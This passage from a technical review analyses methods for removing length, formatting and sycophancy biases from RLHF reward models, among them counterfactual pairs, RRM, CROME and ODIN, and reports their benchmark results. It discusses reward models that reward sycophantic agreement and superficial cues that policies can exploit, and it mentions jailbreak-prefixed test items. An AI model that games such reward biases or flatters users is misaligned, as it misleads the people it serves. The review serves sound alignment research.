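A negative number means that the data favour the feature less than people do, so the developer should add pairs in which the answer with the feature wins. This seems to be true of structure in the Skywork data. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority of judges chose the structured answer in about nine pairs out of ten, and on average 80.7% of the judges sided with the majority. If they agreed equally often whichever answer won, roughly 74% of individual votes went to the structured answer. It won only 65.5% of the one-sided training pairs. By this rule, Bharadwaj and colleagues should have added no pairs against structure, but they added 750.

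The rule is only as precise as the human audit's estimate of $h$. With 100 audit pairs, the standard error of that estimate is up to 5 percentage points. Lowering the estimate from 55% to 50% raises the rule's answer from 191 to 310, and raising it to 60% lowers the answer to 92.

Adding opposing pairs also goes wrong when quality explains the imbalance. In the earlier example in which readers care only about quality, the original data already give $w = 0$. If the developer adds 310 opposing pairs, and the chosen answer is the better one in 80% of them, as in the rest of the data, the weight falls to −0.58, almost as far as the −0.64 that balancing produced. The developer can detect this problem by auditing the trained model, but not by counting wins and losses in the training data. If the model's average probability for the answer with the feature already matches $h$, it needs no new pairs.

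Fine-tuning a finished model needs even more care, because the formula assumes that the developer trains on the old and new pairs together, so that the old wins offset the added losses. To counter biases toward length, vagueness and sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned on the new pairs alone. In the toy model, such a set has no best-fitting weight, because the loss keeps falling as $w$ falls. The final weight then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the number of pairs matters only if it changes either of these. The developer can audit the model periodically during training and stop when it matches the human rate.

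It is safer to use pairs of responses that have the same content but differ in length, and to label them in proportion to people's votes. If a third of votes go to the longer version, it is labelled the better one in a third of the pairs. The best-fitting weight on length then matches people's preference, however many pairs the developer adds and however long training lasts.

### Pairs matched in length

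*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) generated far more data for a single bias. It took 50,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 variants. Half of these kept an answer's content and changed its length, for example by adding filler or summarising. The other half kept the length and changed the content, for example by leaving out details or replacing facts.

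When a scoring model ranked a long answer A above a shorter answer B, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite A to the length of B. If the scoring model then preferred B to the shortened A, they concluded that A had won because of its length and added a pair with B chosen and the shortened A rejected. They counted the original pair as biased if more than half of its variants reversed the ranking in this way, which happened for 47% of pairs. For these pairs, they also added comparisons between an answer and a variant of equal length with altered content, always labelling the original as chosen. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

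Some of these labels are doubtful. The original label favoured the long answer in every pair, perhaps because of its content, and the method overrides that label based on a model's scores. The paper names the scoring model only as OpenLLaMA-3B and elsewhere uses that name for a language model without preference training. Changes to the content also do not always make an answer worse. In the paper's example about a musician's albums, one variant gets the number of an album wrong and another adds the names of hit songs, but the method treats both as inferior to the original.

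A more basic difficulty is that the two answers in each added pair are about the same length. In the toy model, such pairs don't affect the weight for length. They provide evidence about content, so they can reduce length bias only indirectly.

Kim and colleagues tested the data on a small reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. They compared it with ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, which they rebuilt on the same base. Their length-controlled accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly among Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer. All figures are percentages. The averages for the original model are recalculated from its category scores because the published average for RewardBench 2 (25.0) doesn't match them.

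| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Length-controlled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| Original, fine-tuned with LoRA | 49.7 | 28.8 | 24.8 |
| Original, all weights fine-tuned | 50.6 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
| New model from the base, same data | 48.6 | 27.8 | 50.8 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 21.9 | 46.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The original model had a strong length bias, and full fine-tuning doubled its length-controlled accuracy, but only to the level of random guessing. The fine-tuned model's RewardBench score is also at that level. The data may have taught the model to ignore length, or training may have erased most of what it had learned. The main sign of real ability is the fine-tuned model's 46.1% on factuality in RewardBench 2, compared with 36.4% for the original and 25% for guessing.

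The LoRA result supports the concern about equal lengths. Training on more than 400,000 pairs did not change the length bias at all, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues, using adapters of the same rank, shifted their models' choices on length by 15 points with 1,000 pairs. The models and tests differ, but we would expect this contrast if the two responses in a pair must differ in length to correct a length bias directly.

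Kim and colleagues' best evidence comes from policies trained with PPO. The policy trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The policies trained with the two fully trained counterfactual reward models won 30.7% and 32.6%, with answers about half as long. After a statistical adjustment for length, the original model's policy fell to 19.0%, while the other two rose to 36.1% and 37.2%. The ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and won only 11.3%, so short answers alone don't explain the gains, though Kim and colleagues trained ODIN with different software and settings. These results are hard to reconcile with reward models that score no better than chance. The counterfactual data may have improved something that RewardBench doesn't measure, but Kim and colleagues don't identify what.

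### Discovering the bias and checking the rewrites

Bharadwaj et al. and Kim et al. began with a list of known biases, whereas *RewardExplainer* starts by trying to discover a reward model's biases. It trains a language model to explain why the reward model scored one answer above another, for example because of "bullet points or labels". To test an explanation, a second model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one.

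An explanation counts as a possible bias only if it passes this test and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. Fifty pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model, produced six candidates: padding, polished style, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. This is a small sample, especially since only the pairs with disagreements could contribute. Some candidates may also be worth rewarding in some cases. For example, an accurate confidence estimate is helpful, so a reward model that learned to penalise all such estimates would have overcorrected.

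For each bias, GPT-4o added the behaviour to the rejected answers of 500 Skywork pairs. A separate call to GPT-4o then compared each rewritten answer with the chosen one, in random order. A pair was kept only if the chosen answer was still better and the bias appeared only in the rewritten answer. For RM-Mistral, six biases should have given 3,000 candidates, and 775 remained after this check and a length filter. Two other reward models kept 811 and 528 pairs. Some candidates must have failed because the chosen answer already had the behaviour, so the losses don't all reflect poor rewriting. Still, roughly three in four pairs were removed, so a developer who skips the check is probably training on many doubtful labels.

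The researchers mixed the targeted pairs with an equal number of ordinary Skywork pairs and fine-tuned each model with LoRA. They also trained a control on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial cues mislead a model, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy. The style column shows results for one category of RewardHackBench.

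| Reward model | Fine-tuning data | RewardHackBench | Style | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary | 74.8 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Half targeted | 77.8 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Half targeted | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
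| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary | 77.6 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Half targeted | 78.0 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

In the control, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On style, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs added 5.3 points more than ordinary pairs did for FsfairX and 4.4 more for RM-Mistral. The newer Skywork model gained almost nothing, perhaps because its training had already removed most of the bias these benchmarks detect.

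The control's "ordinary" pairs included some debiasing data, because they came from the Skywork collection, and OffsetBias's debiasing pairs make up about a tenth of that collection's original release. This may be why the control did so well. Its result also casts doubt on Bharadwaj and colleagues' improvements, because they had no similar control and part of the change could come from further fine-tuning of any kind.

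### When the pairs miss their target

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, set out to counter six biases they had found by studying the mistakes of language models used as judges. These included preferences for longer answers, for concrete-sounding details, and for answers that continue the user's text instead of following the instruction. They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a given bias, but suitable ones were hard to get, so they asked for particular kinds of error instead. The resulting pairs target attractive but wrong answers in general.

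Park and colleagues created the pairs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 altered an instruction slightly and answered the altered version. They used this polished but off-topic answer as the rejected response and a plainer answer to the original instruction, often from a weaker model, as the chosen one. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. They then discarded failed attempts and any pair that two judge models both got right, which removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

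They trained a reward model on these pairs and part of the data used to train FsfairX, then interpolated between its weights and FsfairX's to produce the final model. They report a significant gain on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench. None of the six biases concerned bold text or lists. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, described earlier, the final model favoured bold text less often than FsfairX did, but lists more often.

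Based on the toy model, this could happen if lists are more common in the chosen answers of the new pairs than in the rejected ones, because such pairs raise the weight for lists whatever the developer intended. The older training data or the averaging of weights could also be responsible.

Pairs with a precise target can also affect other features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for jargon, the plain answer has 9 words and the technical one 15, so a pair meant to discourage jargon also discourages length. Their sample vague answer uses labelled points, so a pair against vagueness may also count against lists. They report changes only in the features they targeted. A developer can count other features on each side of the new pairs before training and audit all of them afterwards. Methods such as RRM and CROME avoid naming a bias.

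### Rewriting errors and costs

Adding a feature to an answer is easier for a language model than removing one, which favours methods that add the feature to the rejected answer. *RewardExplainer* used two language models to rate simple rewrites from 1 to 10, and additions scored about 9.4 while removals scored 8.0 or 8.4. The score for removals rose above 9 when the rewriter first had to locate the phrases that showed the feature.

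Even a highly rated rewriting method can change more than the attribute it targets. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the original answer says that cattle have wings but then denies that they can fly. The rewriter was only supposed to make the answer more direct, and it did this by opening with a clear statement that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the answer also became more accurate. Training on such a rewrite as the rejected answer may penalise a real improvement.

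The reward model could also lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's habits of phrasing instead of the added feature, because GPT-4o had rewritten every rejected answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs and none of the chosen ones. Their audit used the same instructions to add each feature, so this might appear in the results as a reduction in bias. Testing on jargon written by people, or by a different model, would show whether the bias had fallen or the reward model had only learned to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing.

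Automatic checks vary widely in how much they catch. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a rewrite had kept the original's content, but they labelled each training example only by the kind of instruction that had produced it. They then applied the classifier to the same rewrites, and it rejected fewer than 1%. A classifier trained this way can't detect that an instruction regularly fails. The check in *RewardExplainer* is stricter, but it may miss some of the rewriter's errors because both use GPT-4o.

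Generating the text costs far less than having people check the labels. At the rate Reber and colleagues paid for their film reviews, 1,000 rewritten answers would cost little more than a dollar. The 3,000 rewrites for RM-Mistral, each with a check, would cost about $7, or one cent for each pair kept. Having three people confirm the labels of 1,000 pairs at $1 per judgement would cost $3,000. A developer could instead have them check a random sample of 100 pairs for $300, and discard or redo the whole batch if too many labels were wrong.

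## Augmentation that does not need the bias to be named

Training pairs that target a known bias, such as a preference for jargon, won't correct a bias that nobody has noticed. RRM and CROME try to weaken all spurious preferences at once, without a list of features to target. RRM pairs existing answers with prompts they weren't written for, and CROME adds answers that a language model has rewritten. Both produced more accurate reward models, but most of the evidence concerns overall accuracy, and neither paper compares its method with deleting preference pairs.

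### Preferences that ignore the prompt

*RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact as a property of the answers that affects the label regardless of the prompt. Length can be an artifact because an answer is equally long under any prompt, whereas a correct account of photosynthesis is a good answer only if the prompt asks about photosynthesis.

Their causal graph has two routes to the label. The prompt $x$ and the two answers together determine a contextual signal $S$, which measures how much better one answer serves the prompt. The answers alone determine the artifact $A$. Leaving out noise and constants, the probability that the first answer wins is

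$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\, S(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta_a\, A(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

and the aim is a reward model with $\beta_a = 0$. Ordinary preference pairs may not contain enough information to achieve this. Both answers respond to the prompt, so if the better one is always longer, $S$ and $A$ rise together and either can explain the labels. Changing the prompt while keeping the answers separates them, because $S$ changes and $A$ does not.

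An artifact in this sense isn't always spurious. Clear prose helps readers whatever they asked. If readers generally like lists, a preference with weight 0.20 in the toy model, RRM would push that weight towards zero too.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

RRM keeps the original pairs and adds new ones built from the same answers. If only one answer in a new pair was written for the prompt, that answer wins, even if it lost its original comparison. If neither was, the pair is labelled a tie, with a target probability of 0.5.

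Suppose the dataset has two prompts, one asking how to boil an egg and the other why the sky is blue. Each has a chosen answer with a list and a rejected answer in prose. The table gives the label for every pair of answers under each prompt.

| Answers compared | Label under the egg prompt | Label under the sky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Egg list, egg prose | Egg list (original) | Tie |
| Sky list, sky prose | Tie | Sky list (original) |
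| Egg list, sky list | Egg list | Sky list |
| Egg list, sky prose | Egg list | Sky prose |
| Egg prose, sky list | Egg prose | Sky list |
| Egg prose, sky prose | Egg prose | Sky prose |

In the last four rows, the winner changes with the prompt, so no property of the answers alone can predict it. A rule that always picks the list gets both original pairs right, but only two of the four new pairs that have a winner and differ in format.

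The full method combines each prompt's answers with those of two other prompts, chosen by shuffling the dataset twice. This gives eight new pairs with a winner and six ties for every original pair. One of the eight kinds is the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues used earlier. Across the dataset, every answer wins four new pairs and loses four, so every property appears equally often among the winners and losers of these pairs, whether or not anyone has named it.

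The original imbalance remains, but the new pairs dilute it. Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts in the toy model has one structured and one plain answer. The new pairs with a winner add 2,000 wins and 2,000 losses for structure, and the ties add the equivalent of 2,000 more of each. The weight falls from 0.64 to $\ln(4655/4345)$, about 0.07. If the reward model can also recognise off-topic answers with near certainty, the pairs with a winner stop affecting $w$, and the ties alone reduce it to about 0.12.

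### A rule that survives the new pairs

Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes the influence of artifacts. A neural network could still fit all the new pairs and keep its bias. Let $g$ be 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for an off-topic one, and let the score be

$$r = g\,(c + w f)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a structured answer and $c$ is large. On-topic answers then always beat off-topic ones, and two off-topic answers tie at zero. None of the new pairs pushes against $w$, so the original pairs can hold it at 0.64. The proof doesn't rule this out, because format now affects the score only in combination with the prompt.

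Whether real networks learn such a rule has to be tested by experiment. Recognising relevance is also a different skill from judging quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trained a decoder to score how an answer relates to its prompt. The decoder distinguished chosen answers from stylistic rewrites of them with up to 87.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was near 50% when distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones.

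### What RRM changed

Liu, Xiong and colleagues used the 700,000 pairs of the RLHFlow collection and a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, which reads both answers together and gives the probability that the first is better. They first trained an ordinary model on the original pairs and ran it on a random half of the 9.8 million new ones. They kept a new pair only if the model's probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Together with the original pairs, this gave a training set of 2.4 million, so they discarded about two-thirds of the new pairs they checked as too easy.

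Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat-Hard, which contains the trickier chat comparisons, and by 5 on Safety, but fell by 4 on Reasoning. The average rose by only 1.2 points with a 2-billion-parameter model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), from a separate group, also describes the augmentation as effective.

The next table shows the policies' win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, as percentages. ODIN is the reward model with separate outputs for quality and length.

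| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. The policy won about as often as before with answers 29% shorter. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 7.27 to 8.31, though ODIN (8.39) and RRM without ties (8.44) did slightly better.

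The ties made almost no difference, contrary to the toy model. The filter may explain this, because it kept pairs in which the ordinary model was unsure about an off-topic answer or preferred it, and in those cases a pair with a winner still trains the model against the bias. The larger training set may also have contributed to the gains, since RRM trained for more than three times as many steps as the ordinary model and was not compared with a control trained on a set of equal size.

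Only two of the experiments test for bias directly. In one, Liu, Xiong and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen answers and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's candidate answers and counted how often the best-of-n winner contained it. The other experiment did the same with an emoji. In both, RRM selected the marked answers less often than the other reward model. But these artifacts suit the method because they appear at random and are unrelated to the prompt. A developer who knew about the phrase could have deleted the affected pairs and lost only a tenth of the data.

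The shorter answers are indirect evidence of reduced length bias, while RewardBench and MT-Bench measure only general quality. No test compares RRM with human judgements on counterfactual pairs, so overcorrection would go unnoticed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge one version of this risk. Safety matters under every prompt, but their rules can rank an unsafe on-topic answer above a safe off-topic one, or treat a safe and an unsafe answer as tied. They suggest using a separate safety model to remove such pairs.

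### CROME's rewritten answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue that RRM's comparisons are too coarse because they teach a model little about the difference between two relevant answers. In their method, CROME, a language model called the oracle (Gemini 2.0 Flash in most experiments) reads a prompt with its two answers and names five attributes that make an answer to it good. The oracle then rewrites the chosen answer to be worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer to be better on one attribute at a time. CROME pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as preferred. The oracle also checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and no others.

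To counter spurious features, CROME takes two original or rewritten answers to the same prompt, puts them under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. Nobody has to say which features differ. Both kinds of pair pass through the filter that RRM uses, with the same threshold of 0.2, which reduces the data from about 21 times the original size to 3.5 times. Training adds the Bradley–Terry loss and the tie loss with equal weight. (The published formula subtracts the tie loss, presumably a misprint, since minimising it would drive tied scores apart.)

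In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The oracle lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter. To worsen the format, it turns the table into running text, and the table is the preferred answer in the new pair. That is reasonable here because the user asked for a table, but CROME can add evidence in favour of formatting whenever the oracle lists format.

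The tie labels may also teach less than they seem to. Srivastava and colleagues write that the ties teach a model that "bullet points should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant". As described above, a reward model that follows this rule ignores format in off-topic answers but still favours it in relevant ones.

### CROME's results

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, again from Gemma-2-9b-it. reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrases, typos and added text to RewardBench items, and a robust model should still rank the answers the same way. The RewardBench averages come from three training runs. All figures except those in the last row are percentages.

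| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| – Chat-Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| – Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| – Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry model | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.97 | 61.97 | 63.56 |
| reWordBench | 59.97 | 64.68 | 73.07 |
| Correct answer shorter by 100 tokens or more | 63.54 | 67.74 | 83.24 |
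| Average answer length after DPO | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |

CROME's advantage over RRM comes mainly from safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard it was about a point ahead with pairwise models and three points behind with Bradley–Terry models. On reWordBench, CROME led RRM by an average of 9.1 points over 23 transformations in the paper's main comparison, but 5.6 of those points came from three safety transformations that place jailbreak text before a harmful request. When the transformation appended the losing code to the winning code, CROME did 31 points worse.

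The most direct test of length bias uses the 761 RewardBench items in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME beat RRM by more than 15 points on these items, about three times its lead on the whole benchmark. Part of this gap may again reflect safety, because refusals tend to be short and the subset probably contains many of them. A general penalty on length would also raise the score on this subset.

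The results for policies are less encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, in which each new policy wrote the answers for the next round. Compared with the ordinary reward model, CROME made answers less than 4% shorter and RRM made them almost 6% longer. In the original RRM experiment, answers had become 29% shorter. The two experiments used different preference data, and the extra rounds of training could also have amplified a slight remaining preference for length.

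Choosing from more answers also made the chosen answers less safe with all three reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the share of successful attacks on a set of harmful prompts rose from 32.8% when it chose the best of 2 answers to 42.1% when it chose the best of 32. With CROME, the share rose from 32.2% to 39.4%.

### What the ablations support

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions of CROME with other kinds of ties, and one without ties. "Aligned rewrites" are rejected answers rewritten to match the chosen answer's content and compared with that answer under the original prompt. The figures are differences from RRM in percentage points.

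| Ties used | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Mismatched prompts | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Aligned rewrites | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Mismatched prompts and aligned rewrites | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The paper concludes that ties improve robustness and that mismatched prompts work best. That holds on RewardBench, where mismatched ties raised the Chat-Hard score by almost 8 points over having no ties. On reWordBench, they scored one point below having no ties, and the aligned rewrites did best. One would expect this if a model can learn to ignore style under the wrong prompt and still respond to it under the right one. The drop could easily be noise, but it doesn't support the claim that mismatched ties make the model robust to rewording.

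CROME's RewardBench accuracy fell significantly when Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's attributes with five that are often spurious, including length, formatting and emojis. RRM did not catch up with CROME when given 50% more ordinary preference data. CROME's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from more than 8 points to 1.9 when 20,000 Skywork prompts were used instead of UltraFeedback. Writing the new answers cost about $120, compared with $300 to train the RRM baseline.

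### Agreement with the user

Both methods miss biases that depend on the prompt. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reward model favours an answer that agrees. Under a prompt about eggs, the same answer doesn't agree with anything the user said, so a mismatched pair provides no evidence against the bias. In RRM's causal graph, agreement belongs to the contextual signal, which the method preserves. RRM could at most weaken a preference for stock phrases such as "Yes, you are right", which *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses to simulate sycophancy in its training data.

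*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the prompt-dependent form by sampling 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each prompt that contained a misconception. For a significant share of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had ranked correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork model then switched to the wrong answer in 51% of multiple-choice maths questions and 24% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

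CROME's rewritten answers could reduce sycophancy, for example if the oracle identifies accuracy as an attribute and corrects an answer that agreed with a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues did not test their reward model for sycophancy. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate the training answers for it and found the improved versions no more sycophantic than the originals, which shows only that the rewriting added no obvious flattery.

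### The oracle's own preferences

CROME relies on a language model's judgement of what makes an answer good instead of a list of biases. The same model then produces and checks the rewrites, so a mistaken preference could pass through every stage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, a Gemma model labelled preferences guided by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

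Srivastava and colleagues argue that CROME does more than copy its oracle, because the trained reward model scored 87.9% on RewardBench, while Gemini, the oracle, scored 85.0% as a judge. But a reward model can outscore its oracle and still share the oracle's preferences. The choice of oracle also matters, since the reWordBench score fell from 73.1% to 67.9% when they used Gemma 3 27B instead.

On a sample of 50 questions, the two oracles named attributes that overlapped by about 70% to 74%, as measured using two other language models. Google developed both oracles, so this agreement is weak evidence that the attributes are the ones people care about.

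## Penalising the bias during training or subtracting it afterwards

A developer can also keep all the preference pairs unchanged and either change the training loss or correct the scores of a finished reward model. But most of these methods treat any correlation between the score and length or format as bias, so they can also remove a correlation that exists because better answers tend to have that length or format.

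### Separate scores for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, both linear layers on top of the same network. One output, $r^Q$, is meant to measure quality, and the other, $r^L$, to measure length. During training, their sum predicts which answer wins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_c)+r^L(x,y_c)-r^Q(x,y_r)-r^L(x,y_r)\big)$$

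A penalty then decides which output learns what. Let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation over the answers in a training batch and $\text{len}$ the number of tokens. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{len})$$

Its lowest value is −1, which it reaches when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates with it perfectly. Chen and colleagues compute it separately for the chosen and the rejected answers. They add one more term that pushes the weight vectors of the two outputs, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards a right angle, so the full loss is

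$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_L\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}^{\text{chosen}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}^{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda_O\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

with both coefficients set to 1. Training could shrink the penalties by setting $W_Q$ to zero, and weight normalisation prevents this. When training ends, the developer discards the length output and gives the policy only $r^Q$.

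The same method can be applied to structure in the toy model. Fitting the 1,000 one-sided pairs still requires a total weight of 0.64 on structure. If structure is unrelated to quality, the quality score is uncorrelated with structure only when its own weight on structure is zero. The other output therefore carries the whole 0.64, and the developer discards that output. Unlike deleting the one-sided pairs, the penalty holds the quality score's weight on structure at zero, and the model can still learn about quality from those pairs.

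Chen and colleagues trained their model from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%, even though the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of those pairs.

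### What zero correlation leaves in place

Accuracy on two subsets of the test pairs shows that the length bias persists, although these results suggest it is almost gone. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | Longer answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 | 78 |
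| Length penalty only | 83.3 | 44.8 | 74 |
| Length penalty and right-angle term | 82.4 | 45.4 | 73 |

The full method still ranks the longer answer first in 73% of pairs, more often than people do. A model that was right 69% of the time, whichever answer was longer, would rank the longer one first in only 56% of pairs. The quality score therefore still favours length or something correlated with it, such as detail.

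The correlation can disappear while this preference remains because the penalty compares answers to different prompts, whereas a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt. Let $m$ be the typical length of the answers to a prompt and $d$ the number of tokens by which a particular answer exceeds it, and suppose the score is

$$r = w\,d - c\,m$$

If $m$ and $d$ are unrelated, the covariance between this score and the answer's length, $m+d$, is $w\operatorname{Var}(d) - c\operatorname{Var}(m)$. For any $w$, this is zero when $c = w\operatorname{Var}(d)/\operatorname{Var}(m)$. The term $c\,m$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that call for long ones, without changing how the answers to any prompt are ranked. Chen and colleagues report the correlation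 only across the whole test set, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from this.

Policies trained on ODIN's quality score improved. GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model, which averaged 220 tokens. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, the policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model. This held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the ordinary reward model was given more tuning, including length penalties during policy training. Eight college students also compared policies whose answers were about the same length, and they preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

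In later work, ODIN did well in the RRM experiments described earlier but badly in those of Kim and colleagues.

### Counting bold words and list items

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-output method to formatting. Unlike length, formatting has no ready-made measure, so they used counts of bold words and list items. They left out the orthogonality term.

Rare formats make the correlation unstable. Suppose that 1% of answers contain bold text and a batch has 128 chosen answers. About 28% of batches then contain no bold text at all, and the correlation is undefined. Another 36% contain exactly one such answer. If that answer has score $r_k$, and the batch has mean score $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the correlation is

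$$\rho = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s\sqrt{127}}$$

whatever the number of bold words. The penalty is zero only if the answer gets exactly the average score. It therefore pulls an excellent answer down and a poor one up because each happens to be the only one in its batch with bold text.

To solve this, Zhang and colleagues reordered the data, separating the pairs that contained the pattern from those that didn't, so that the pattern was no longer spread thinly across all batches. They also skipped the penalty wherever the count was zero for every answer. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback, in percentages, with a penalty coefficient of 0.2. The RewardBench figures cover the same filtered items as the deletion experiment.

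| Penalised | Reordered | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold | No | 53.5 | – | 81.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Bold | Yes | 52.5 | – | 97.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Lists | No | – | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| Lists | Yes | – | 54.0 | 97.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
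| Both | Yes | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Without reordering, the bold penalty removed nearly all of the measured bias but lowered the Chat score by 17 points. Reordering recovered 16 of those points. The list penalty did less damage, as expected if sparsity is the cause, since lists are much more common than bold text. At a coefficient of 0.1, it did almost no damage even without reordering.

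According to the paper, the evaluation used only the output trained to correlate with the format. This looks like a writing error, because that output should favour bold text and lists almost every time, but the win rates are close to 50%. The results make sense only if they come from the quality output.

This is the best available comparison between a penalty and deletion, because both experiments started from the same 71,600 pairs and the same base model. Both methods brought the win rates close to 50%. Average accuracy was 85.7% with the penalty and 78.4% after deletion. Because the model with the penalty was trained on more than twice as many pairs, the comparison supports the claim that deleting lists lowers accuracy, but not the claim that deletion leaves the bias in place.

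Zhang and colleagues also had the ordinary and the debiased reward model rank the answers of several chat models. With the debiased model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell three. The researchers didn't compare either ranking with human judgements of the same answers, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

### Quality that correlates with format

A correlation penalty has the same weakness as balancing. In the earlier example where readers care only about quality, the correct weights are 1.39 for quality and 0 for structure.

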